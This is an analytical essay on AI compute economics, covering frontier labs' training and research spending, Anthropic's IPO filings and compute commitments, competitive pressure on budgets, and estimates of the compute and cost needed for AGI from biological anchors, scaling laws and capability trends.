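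Barnett's own argument is that cheaper AI will take a larger share of total spending if businesses can easily use it in place of other things they pay for, such as human work, and a smaller share if they need it only alongside those things. The history of computers fits both cases. Between 1945 and 2006, the cost of a computation fell by a factor of more than a trillion. US spending on computing rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% of GDP in 2000, then fell to about 0.6% by early 2025. Barnett suggests that the market became saturated, since a second phone is of little use to someone who already has one.

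The reinvestment model changes if value levels off in this way. Suppose the value of effective compute approaches a ceiling v ever more slowly, following v × (1 − e^(−AS/k)), where k sets how much compute it takes to get near the ceiling. The best budget is then (k / A) × ln(vA / k), which first rises with efficiency and later falls. If the ceiling is worth 1.2 times the cost of getting about two-thirds of the way there, a fourfold efficiency gain more than doubles the budget. If it is worth ten times that cost, the same gain cuts the budget by 60%. Rising budgets in the early years of a technology are therefore weak evidence that they will keep rising.

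Barnett thinks AI spending will not follow the same path as spending on computers because AI can replace labour. US workers receive about 60% of GDP, so if businesses spent as much on AI as they now spend on wages, spending on computing would rise 100-fold. Most of that money would presumably pay for running models rather than training them, although a larger market would also justify larger training budgets. He grants that better methods would eventually reduce spending if progress stalled near the level of the chatbots available when he wrote. He also notes that investment in AI chips has risen more than a thousandfold while methods improved. This shows that spending can rise as efficiency improves, but not that efficiency caused the rise.

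The people arguing for investment have also said that AI's value might lag behind its abilities. Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026) reports an August 2026 interview in which Altman admitted that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly and had underestimated the inertia of companies and people. He still copies, pastes and keeps to-do lists as he did before. Daniela Amodei told CNBC that even when models keep improving, businesses can be slow to adopt them for "human reasons", such as procurement and unclear uses. The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"* reports her saying that the exponential trend had held every year despite her colleagues' doubts but might not continue.

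Dario Amodei expects spending growth to end eventually. When he spoke to Patel, computing capacity was tripling each year, and he thought AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. Spending on computing cannot outgrow the economy for long at those rates. He said companies would eventually spend about as much on each new model as on the last and rely on better methods for improvement. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) likewise concludes that after a few more years, continued scaling would require an economic transformation. Altman's claim of "super-exponential" value can hold only for a limited period, since no product can be worth more than the whole economy.

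### Competition

Companies might spend heavily even if better AI models added little to the total value of AI, because customers who can choose will usually want the best one. This makes a lead over rivals valuable in a way that the model above doesn't include.

Suppose three equal companies divide a market worth $300 billion a year in proportion to their effective compute. Each gains by spending more until its budget reaches about $67 billion, so together they spend $200 billion. A more efficient method that reaches all three doesn't change this total, because their shares stay the same. A company with no rivals would have no reason to spend anything to win market share.

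All three would be better off if each spent half as much, since their market shares would not change. But if two of them cut their budgets to $33 billion and the third did not, the third would have half the market instead of a third of it. It would earn an extra $50 billion by spending $33 billion more than each of the others. No company can safely cut back alone, even if all of them would like to.

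This is a simplification, since customers also care about price, reliability and habit. But people in the industry describe their position in similar terms. In the summary of *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), a July interview, Brockman argues that computing will decide the AI race. When Amodei asked whether $1 trillion a year of computing was much better than $300 billion, Patel replied that it was if a competitor was buying a trillion. Amodei conceded "some gain" but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. He expects companies to "compete to push their research budgets up", but thinks they can still make a profit because there are only three or four large ones. The cost of entry keeps others out, and their models differ enough that they don't have to compete on price alone.

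Amodei has a safety reason to dislike this competition. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress and warned of a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Anthropic would admit outside evaluators on its own, but slowing down would require coordination among companies and some help from governments, so that nobody lost commercial advantage. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed that the law set the pace. He acknowledged that Anthropic also speeds up the field by trying to lead. If competition drives much of the spending, such rules could slow spending growth without changing anyone's view of what AI is worth.

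### What the speakers stand to gain

Altman and Amodei both raise money on the claim that larger budgets will pay off. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment in February, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Nvidia invested $30 billion and Amazon $50 billion. The two companies sell OpenAI chips and cloud computing, so they profit when it spends more. Altman made his remarks about flooding the market two weeks later, at an infrastructure conference held by BlackRock, one of the world's largest investors. His interviewer spoke of both BlackRock and OpenAI as "we".

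OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has told investors that the company would have gained customers and revenue faster with more computing. Tom's Hardware calls this a strong statement given OpenAI's finances. The company's computing and revenue have grown together, but this is weak evidence for her claim, because a company that expects more customers also buys more computing.

Anthropic's interests are similar. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that while Anthropic was preparing its stock market listing, it was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion a year. He describes the industry as a race for market share and investors' cash, and Anthropic was winning that race at the time. Even Amodei's warnings about overspending are useful to the company. He told Patel that some rivals seemed not to have "written down the spreadsheet", which makes Anthropic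 look like the safer investment.

None of this makes the argument wrong. Both companies have staked their survival on it, although largely with outside funding. But the statements each man makes against his own interest deserve more weight than the rest. Altman admits that businesses have adopted AI more slowly than he expected. Amodei says that a company that buys computing capacity to match a forecast could be ruined if the forecast is off by a single year.

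## What leading AI companies spend on training and research

Altman and Amodei argue from forecasts, but outsiders can increasingly check what the companies have already spent. For years, the public had only estimates, mostly for single training runs, but in late 2026 Anthropic released detailed accounts as it prepared to sell shares to the public. The largest known final training run cost roughly $1 billion. A leading company spends tens of billions of dollars a year on all its computing, and has contracted to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth in future.

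### The cost of a single final run

Developers rarely publish the cost of a final run, so outsiders usually calculate it from the training compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use the formula

**cost = F / (s × u × 3600) × r**

F is the number of operations in the run, and s is a chip's peak speed in operations per second. The utilisation, u, is the share of that speed the run achieves, and r is the price of renting a chip for an hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so the fraction gives the number of chip-hours.

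Utilisation is the hardest of these to know. Denain and Wu assume 15–35% for pretraining on Nvidia's H800 chips and less for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating answers. They use a rental price of $1.50 to $3 an hour.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Epoch AI knew more about the chips used to train it than about the number of operations, partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona. It estimated that OpenAI used 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. The geometric midpoints of those ranges give 185 million chip-hours, which would cost $370 million at $2 an hour. Using the low end of every range, including the price, gives a cost of $130 million, and using the high end gives $1.2 billion.

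The table applies the formula to other models as if developers had trained them all on H100s at 40% utilisation. For GPT-4.5, it instead calculates the number of operations from the chip-hours.

| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 million | $30 million |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | 2025 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 185 million | $370 million |
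| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 350 million | $700 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | 9.4 × 10²⁶ | 660 million | $1.3 billion |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra comes from Our World in Data's December 2026 summary of Epoch AI's database. It is the highest estimate in the database, so GPT-6 Astra, not Grok 4, is the largest training run with a public estimate. About half of the notable models in the database have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones. The seven largest estimates are all for models from OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google, so a larger run at Anthropic, for example, could be missing.

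The costs in the table are rough estimates. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on older chips that did less work per dollar, which helps explain why Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million is over three times the estimate here. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra would fall to about $700 million if its chips did twice as much work per dollar as the H100, or rise to $2.6 billion if utilisation were 20%.

### Research compute

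A company's final training runs account for a small part of what it spends on computing for research. The best-known evidence is Epoch AI's estimate that OpenAI's computing cost $6.8 billion in 2024, including $5 billion for research and development. OpenAI had shown investors documents, later seen by journalists, in which it expected to spend $3 billion on computing for training, $1.8 billion on inference, and $1 billion on "research compute" whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed a period of two years, which would put the cost of the research computing OpenAI used in 2024 at $2 billion. OpenAI rented nearly all of this computing, so the figures exclude what its suppliers paid to build data centres.

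Epoch AI estimated that the final runs for models OpenAI released or announced between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025 cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion spent on research compute. GPT-4.5 probably accounted for most of the $480 million. The rest of the $5 billion went to experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

The 9.6% figure depends on some guesswork, but no plausible correction would make final runs the main expense. If OpenAI was spreading its research costs over three years, research compute was $6 billion and the share falls to 8%. If the $1 billion was the full cost for the year, research compute was $4 billion and the share rises to 12%. The documents also date from September 2024, so their figures for the last months of the year are projections.

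Denain and Wu found the same pattern at the much smaller MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research compute when they went public in Hong Kong.

| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |

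For every dollar spent on final training runs, OpenAI spent about $10 on research compute in total, Z.ai $8 and MiniMax $4. If similar ratios held for DeepSeek, the $5.6 million it reported for V3 would imply research compute of $25 million to $58 million. This is only an illustration, because the ratios cover a year's work on all of a company's models and may not hold for a single model.

These figures give mixed support to the idea that followers need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, like Z.ai's.

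These are all shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations, because chips often sit idle during research while staff fix errors or wait for the next experiment. If OpenAI used its chips twice as efficiently in final runs as in other research, those runs accounted for about 18% of the operations and 9.6% of the spending.

### Anthropic's accounts

Companies file a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, is better evidence than leaked projections because it reports actual expenses. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*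 (2026).

Most of that money went to research and development, and Anthropic estimated that less than a third went to serving customers (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion, or 27% of the total. The other $6.5 billion includes the cost of Claude use by Anthropic's own staff, so research compute was between $4.5 billion (half the total) and $6.5 billion in six months, or about two to two and a half times OpenAI's pace in 2024. Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing must include other costs, because it is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing.

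A week later, Anthropic filed its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which added figures for the third quarter. The investment research firm Sacra lists the new totals in its profile *Anthropic*.

| Period | Compute and infrastructure expense | Compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | $2.3 billion | |
| Third quarter of 2025 | $2.0 billion | |
| First half of 2026 | $8.9 billion | 3.8x |
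| Third quarter of 2026 | $9.9 billion | 4.8x |

Anthropic spent more on computing in the third quarter than in the previous six months. Computing made up 56% of that quarter's operating expenses, which *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts at $17.5 billion.

Some of the increase came from higher prices rather than more computing. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that computing under short-term contracts "currently costs significantly more" than under multi-year ones. Short-term contracts accounted for $5.0 billion, just over half of the quarter's computing bill. If short-term prices were, for illustration, 50% higher, the same computing would have cost Anthropic about $8.2 billion under multi-year contracts.

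At an annual rate, the third quarter's bill was 91 times the $433 million Anthropic spent in 2023, which is growth of 4.2x a year. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts OpenAI's growth at about 3x a year. Anthropic started from a much lower level, so it could grow faster while still spending less than OpenAI.

OpenAI's own figures are less certain. According to Epoch AI, the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That puts 2025 at about $17 billion, up from $6.8 billion in 2024. Spending would grow by an average of 2.7x a year from 2024 to 2026.

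Even forecasts for the current year go out of date quickly. In April, Kim (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion in 2026 on training and running models. OpenAI accounted for $50 billion of that, leaving about $15 billion for Anthropic. But Anthropic had already spent $18.8 billion by the end of September, and would reach $28.7 billion for the year even if its spending stayed at the third-quarter rate.

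### Contracts for future computing

The largest numbers in the news are compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or lease computing in future years. Anthropic left the overall total blank in its October filing, as Rijo points out, so journalists added up the contracts themselves and got different answers:

- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, counted $542–567 billion. This consists of $417 billion for deals that start in 2026 or 2027 and last up to 20 years, and $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.
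- The Culled Criterion's *Can AI Revenue Growth Pay for a $637 Billion Compute Tab?*, an AI-assisted article, gave about $637 billion.
- Kahn counted at least $475 billion for cloud computing and up to $750 billion with chip leases. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported the same upper total from a draft of the filing, and it included up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the total at roughly $800 billion, as did Downing.

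The totals differ mainly because they include different kinds of contract. Kahn lists $389.9 billion for Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft. Adding Parekh's figure of up to $86 billion for two smaller cloud companies, Nscale and Lambda, gives $476 billion, which matches Kahn's cloud total. Adding over $160 billion for Google-designed chips supplied through Broadcom brings the sum to about $636 billion. Anthropic also expects to pay $150–175 billion under deals with no fixed dollar amount, which would bring the total to $786–811 billion. These sums fit the $637 billion and $800 billion figures well, though other combinations might fit too. Forlini's total must omit some contracts, because the cloud deals alone come to more than $417 billion.

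Anthropic's November amendment gave an official total of $895.4 billion in commitments. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026), this covers purchase agreements and leases, including leases that have not started and deals signed after September 30. It excludes the $150–175 billion without fixed amounts, so it should be compared with the press figure of $637 billion, which is $258 billion lower. Anthropic's contract with Google's cloud business grew by only $6.8 billion between the two filings. A larger part of the difference may be the $125.2 billion in leases for Anthropic Direct, the company's plan for dedicated data centres that partners will run for it. The source of the rest is unclear.

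The payments are spread over almost two decades. The table is based on the assumption that the $69.8 billion due in the first twelve months is part of the $447.5 billion that Anthropic expects to incur through 2030.

| Period | Committed | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 – September 2027 | $70 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 – December 2030 | $378 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 – 2045 | $448 billion | $30 billion |

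About $214 billion of this total, or 24%, is not binding because it belongs to deals that one side can still end or that depend on conditions not yet met. Some of the other deals require Anthropic to pay even for computing it doesn't use. The total covers serving customers as well as research, so it is not a training budget or an estimate of what AGI would cost.

Anthropic's contracts commit it to a high level of spending but not to continued growth at today's pace. If its computing bill kept growing 4x a year, it would reach about $94 billion in the twelve months to September 2027, and the contracts cover three-quarters of that. The committed amounts then grow only about 1.3x a year through 2030. To stay on its current trend, Anthropic would have to sign far larger deals than it has so far.

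OpenAI's commitments are similar in size. Parekh (2026) put them at $750 billion in September, but companies and journalists count commitments so differently that a close comparison with Anthropic's total would mean little.

### Slower growth in the largest training runs

The largest known training runs have recently grown much more slowly than total spending. GPT-6 Astra came out about 14 months after Grok 4 and used 1.9 times as much training compute, or 1.7x growth a year. On the longer trend of 5x a year, it would have used 6.5 times as much as Grok 4. Compute estimates are missing for other new models, one of which may have used more, so the apparent slowdown could be partly due to companies' secrecy.

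OpenAI's models show a similar change. Epoch AI notes that the company used to raise training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but that GPT-5 broke this pattern. GPT-5 used about 10²⁶ FLOP, which is five times as much as GPT-4, less than GPT-4.5, and about a fifth as much as Grok 4. GPT-6 Astra then used about nine times as much as GPT-5. Training compute therefore rose about 45-fold over two generations, whereas the old pattern would have raised it 10,000-fold.

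Models kept improving in the year before Epoch AI's February 2026 survey, even though training compute grew little. This is good evidence that not every advance needs a much larger training run. It is weaker evidence that progress has become cheap, because OpenAI's total spending on computing rose about 2.5-fold between 2024 and 2025. The extra money may have paid for the experiments, data and reinforcement learning that made the newer models better.

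Epoch AI expected the lull to end. Companies were acquiring computing power faster than they were enlarging their training runs, which would leave them plenty for a bigger run, so training compute could start growing rapidly again. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more than GPT-4.5. On the estimates above, GPT-6 Astra used about 3.6 times as much, which is still a modest increase by OpenAI's earlier standards.

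### Where the money goes now

Final runs have probably become a smaller part of the budget. GPT-4.5's final run cost about 5% of what OpenAI spent on computing in 2024. If GPT-6 Astra's final run cost $1.3 billion, it would be under 3% of the $50 billion planned for 2026. Uncertainty about chips and utilisation widens that to between 1% and 5%, so the share may not have fallen, but it is unlikely to have risen much.

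The share of the difference that went to reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. Even for OpenAI's early reasoning models, Epoch AI could only assume that this stage took between 1% and 30% of the compute used for the underlying model. Experiments and data generation together already took up most research compute in 2024, and no later breakdown shows whether their share has grown.

Serving customers has not displaced research, at least at Anthropic. Kahn reports that the cost of serving customers rose 135% between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The total computing bill rose 283%, so customers' share of it fell from about 44% to 27%, assuming nearly all of the cost of serving them is computing. Customers' share of OpenAI's computing bill was 26% in 2024. Anthropic's revenue grew much faster than either cost, which let it spend more on research without reducing the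 computing it provided to customers.

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training in 2025. The company's total computing bill that year was probably between $6.4 billion and $7.7 billion, assuming the fourth-quarter bill fell between those of the quarters before and after. On that estimate, training made up 53–64% of the total, compared with up to 73% for research and internal use in the first half of 2026.

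Research and inference also overlap more than company accounts show. A model that writes synthetic data or attempts problems during reinforcement learning is doing inference, but the company pays for it out of its research budget. Inference may therefore be taking up a growing share of computing even while the share used to serve customers shrinks.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, projects that the leading company will eventually use 35% of its computing for research experiments, 20% for synthetic data, and about 20% each for training runs and outside customers. Anthropic's 27% for customers is fairly close to the projected share. The figures reported from its accounts do not break down research spending, so outsiders cannot yet compare the other shares.

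## How much computing AGI might need, and what it would cost

Company accounts show how much computing the leading companies buy, but not how much AGI would need, F(k) in the cost identity. Researchers have estimated it from the human brain, scaling laws and trends in what models can do. Their estimates span more than ten orders of magnitude.

### What the brain suggests

The human brain shows that general intelligence can run on very little energy. It uses about 20 watts, or about 5,600 kilowatt-hours over the first 32 years of life, which would cost less than $1,000 at typical American electricity prices.

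The brain also seems to use a modest amount of computing. Cotra (2020) estimates in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* that it performs roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, about the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Over 32 years that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute. Doing that much computation on H100s at 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour would cost about $1.4 million.

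OpenAI probably used almost a thousand times that on GPT-6 Astra's final training run alone, so today's methods must learn far less efficiently than a child does. Evolution may have given babies a head start with faces, objects and language. Models also need much more data. Cotra calculates that GPT-3's training text amounts to about 100 human lifetimes of reading. DeepSeek-V3's training text was about 50 times as long as GPT-3's. The brain therefore shows what is physically possible, but not how much computing present methods need.

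Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to bridge that gap. She asked how much compute it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose effects would rival the Industrial Revolution. She weighed six hypotheses, which she called biological anchors. For four of them she used the formula

**training compute = f × H × K × P^α**

Here f is the number of operations the model performs while processing as much as a person takes in during one second. Cotra set it at about 10¹⁶, ten times her figure for the brain, because she judged 2020 designs less efficient. P is the number of parameters, and K × P^α is the number of training examples they require. H is the horizon, the seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has improved the model. The horizon is brief for predicting the next word and could be months for learning a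 new profession.

The table combines Cotra's weights with the medians in Epoch AI's summary of her work. The last column converts the medians into today's prices, assuming methods have improved 3x a year for six years.

| Hypothesis | What sets the requirement | Weight | Median FLOP, 2020 methods | Cost today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computing from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 5% | 10²⁸ | $19 million |
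| Short horizon | A brain-like network with feedback within 17 minutes | 20% | 10³² | $190 billion |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% | 10³³ | $1.9 trillion |
| Medium horizon | Feedback within 12 days | 30% | 3 × 10³⁴ | $58 trillion |
| Long horizon | Feedback within 32 years | 15% | 10³⁷ | $19,000 trillion |
| Evolution | All animal brains since the first neurons | 10% | 10⁴¹ | $190 million trillion |

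Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that even the evolution figure is too low. Companies have already spent far more than $19 million on single runs, which is strong evidence against the lifetime median. The costs in the other rows depend strongly on the assumed rate of progress. At 10x a year, the medium-horizon run would cost $42 billion today, and at 2x it would cost $660 trillion, several times the world's annual output.

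Cotra combined these requirements with forecasts of chip prices, algorithmic progress and spending, and got a median date of 2052, which now looks too late. The Astral Codex Ten post *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes most of the error to underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's study of image classifiers and assumed that algorithmic efficiency grew about 1.3x a year, while later estimates are nearer 3x. As a result, effective compute grew 10.7x a year instead of the expected 3.6x. The medium-horizon median is about 100 billion times GPT-3's training compute. Closing that gap takes 20 years at 3.6x a year, but 11 at 10.7x.

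The choice of anchor mattered much less. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's dates would barely have changed if she had used only the brain anchor with a horizon of hours to days. A later model by Tom Davidson, which takes its computing requirement from Cotra's method, gives a date of 2030 with updated growth rates. GATE, a similar model from Epoch AI, gives 2034.

### A requirement from scaling laws

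The Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu proposed at Epoch AI in 2023, bases its estimate on how well a model imitates human writing instead of on a comparison with biology. Epoch AI reasons that if experts could not tell a model's scientific papers from human ones, the model could probably do work that would transform the economy. The approach therefore estimates how much compute a model would need to pass this test.

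The reducible loss, L − E, measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a machine wrote the text. People are worse judges and need s times as much text. For a judge who wants to be right with odds of nine to one, a simplified version of the calculation is

**tokens needed = s × ln 9 / (L − E)**

Epoch AI's central values are about 21,000 tokens, a few times the length of a typical paper, and a slowdown s of 53. With these values, the reducible loss must fall to about 0.0056. Under the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted for Chinchilla, reaching that loss takes roughly 10³⁴ FLOP with 2023 methods.

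Epoch AI regards such a figure as a soft upper bound, because automating research may take less computing than imitating people almost perfectly. It therefore multiplies the number of orders of magnitude between the estimate and 10²⁵ FLOP by five-sevenths, which lowers 10³⁴ to about 3 × 10³¹. If methods have improved 3x a year since 2023, the lower figure is about 1,200 times the effective compute of GPT-6 Astra.

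The compute required in the calculation above is extremely sensitive to s, rising with roughly its 6.5th power. Epoch AI took s from an internal poll, and the middle 70% of the distribution runs from about 10 to 290. Moving from one end of that range to the other changes the unadjusted requirement by more than nine orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's full simulation gave a median date of 2029, but its 80% range ran from 2025 to 2084.

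### Extrapolating from what models can do

Forecasters now have a better option than either method, because they can measure how quickly models are approaching particular human jobs. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) takes this approach. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters estimated the effective compute needed for that milestone by extending a trend in time horizons measured by the testing organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the software tasks it can complete with a given reliability, based on how long they take humans.

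The trend is easy to measure, but nobody knows which horizon corresponds to replacing engineers, or whether horizons will keep growing exponentially or even faster. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, found that assuming plain exponential growth delayed the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034.

In August 2026 the group added two more ways to set the requirement, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up their engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives uplift the most weight. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2x today and reaches 20x with the Automated Coder, and that its excess over 1 doubles every five months. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That points to spring 2028, close to the mid-2028 median he had given in AI Futures Project's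 *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

At 10.7x growth a year, 21 months correspond to about 65 times today's effective compute. But estimates of present uplift vary a lot:

- A METR study found an uplift as low as 1.04x, though METR thinks its figures are biased downwards. Starting there, the milestone is 44 months and about 6,500 times today's effective compute away.
- Anthropic's staff estimated 4x on average in an April 2026 survey, and they may be biased upwards. Starting there, it is 13 months and 14 times away.

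AGI requires more than programming, so it probably needs more computing than an Automated Coder does. The forecasts also assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, thinks the model is overconfident and gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030.

Even so, these estimates are more useful than the brain anchors, because they start from current systems and leave much less to guesswork. Their main weakness is that they assume a single compute requirement. Capability also depends on post-training and longer reasoning, and the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* calls the notion that training compute alone determines capability "increasingly fraught".

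### Waiting or spending

To see what a gap of this size means for budgets, suppose that the best training run today costs $1 billion and that AGI needs 1,000 times its effective compute, a multiple within the ranges above. Suppose also that chip performance per dollar grows 1.4x a year, slightly slower than its recent 1.49x.

An AGI training run would cost $1 trillion today. If algorithms improve 3x a year, each dollar buys 4.2 times as much effective compute every year, so the price falls to $57 billion after two years and about $3 billion after four. A company with a $1 billion budget could afford the run in 4.8 years if its budget stayed the same, or in 2.7 years, at a cost of $20 billion, if it tripled its budget every year.

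In general, if AGI needs R times today's effective compute, the time it takes is

**t = ln R / ln(a × h × s)**

where a, h and s are now the yearly growth factors of algorithms, hardware and spending. The final run costs $1 billion × s^t.

| Algorithmic progress | Cost after 2 years | Cost after 4 years | Wait with a flat budget | Wait if the budget triples yearly | Cost of that run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
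| 2x a year | $128 billion | $16 billion | 6.7 years | 3.2 years | $35 billion |
| 3x a year | $57 billion | $3.2 billion | 4.8 years | 2.7 years | $20 billion |
| 10x a year | $5.1 billion | $26 million | 2.6 years | 1.8 years | $7.6 billion |

Tripling the budget brings AGI forward by 3.5 years if algorithms improve 2x a year, by 2.1 years at 3x and by less than 10 months at 10x. In every row, each year saved adds roughly $9–10 billion to the cost of the final run. Whether that is worth paying depends on how much AGI would earn and whether a rival would otherwise build it first.

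In 2024, OpenAI used about ten times as much compute for research as for final training runs. At that ratio, research computing would add about $200 billion to the cost of a $20 billion final run.

A larger compute requirement raises the cost faster than it lengthens the wait. If AGI needs a million times today's effective compute instead of a thousand, both waits in the 3x row double, to 9.6 and 5.5 years. But the company that triples its budget spends $400 billion on its final run, 20 times as much as it would if AGI needed only a thousand times today's effective compute.

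Increasing spending would save more time if some of the gains from better methods appeared only in larger runs. Suppose the company with the flat budget therefore gets only 2x a year from better methods, while the company with the growing budget still gets 3x. The company with the flat budget then takes 6.7 years instead of 4.8, so growing its budget would save it 4 years instead of 2.1.

The starting price of $1 trillion would also be lower. If the advantage of current methods grew with the 0.1 power of compute, a run about 530 times as large would be enough and would cost $530 billion. Where progress comes from better data, which often helps small runs as much as large ones, the original figures are more accurate.

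### The price in Claude Shannon's day

The hardware part of this trade between money and time has a much longer record. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon showed that statistics could predict what comes next in an English text from the words before it. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* estimates the cost, on computers from his time onward, of 10²⁶ FLOP, which is roughly the training compute of a model such as Anthropic's Claude Opus.

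| Year | Computer | Cost in today's dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | ENIAC | $9 billion trillion |
| 2012 | Titan supercomputer | $12 billion |
| 2026 | Rented H100 chips | $105 million |

The first figure is about 70 million times the current output of the world economy. Between 1946 and 2012, the cost fell by a factor of about 750 billion, or 1.5x a year. Since 2012 it has fallen by a factor of 114, or 1.4x a year. The 1.4x in the worked example is therefore consistent with the past 80 years.

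The calculation covers only hardware and electricity. A government could have afforded $12 billion in 2012, but nobody had the methods or the training data to build the model. If algorithms have improved even 2x a year since then, matching it with 2012 methods would have cost about $200 trillion.

The record also shows that a large budget can close a gap of a few orders of magnitude in computing without a wait for better hardware, but no budget could have closed the gap in 1946. By the same reasoning, MIT FutureTech suggests that a burst of investment may be enough to achieve transformative AI if it is only a few orders of magnitude away. If it is much further off and larger models don't pay for themselves, companies may have to wait decades for better chips.

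### Whether the missing ingredient is ideas

All these calculations assume that enough effective compute eventually produces AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus disputes this in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*. He argues that scaling has not led to AGI, that companies need new architectures, and that spending trillions of dollars on data centres makes no sense. He cites Altman's bet that researchers will find an architecture that improves on the Transformer as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM, and treats it as evidence that insiders are losing faith in scaling. He also lists Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among those who no longer think scaling is enough.

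In terms of the cost identity, the sceptics hold that F(k) is infinite for AGI with present methods, so no budget would be large enough. The best evidence for this view is how much data models need. People also keep learning on the job, while a model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. Kokotajlo, who expects AGI soon, names data efficiency and continual learning as the two limitations he finds most plausible, though he is not sure that automating AI research requires solving either.

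Recent progress supports the sceptics in one respect. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the Astral Codex Ten post, attributes the recent speed-up to a new idea, having models use more compute while answering, and not just to a bigger training run.

But the same progress has repeatedly disproved claims about what language models could never do. In 2022 LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" would not learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. GPT-4 answered that question correctly the following year. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, made forecasts for the year. By March she thought her software forecasts were "much too conservative", she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes AI proving dozens of theorems.

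None of this proves that continual learning will be solved in the same way. Marcus is right that scaling has not yet produced AGI, but most of the forecasts above put AGI in 2028 or later, so its absence today is weak evidence against them. To defend his stronger claim, that scaling will never produce AGI, he has to explain why models keep gaining abilities that critics thought required a different design.

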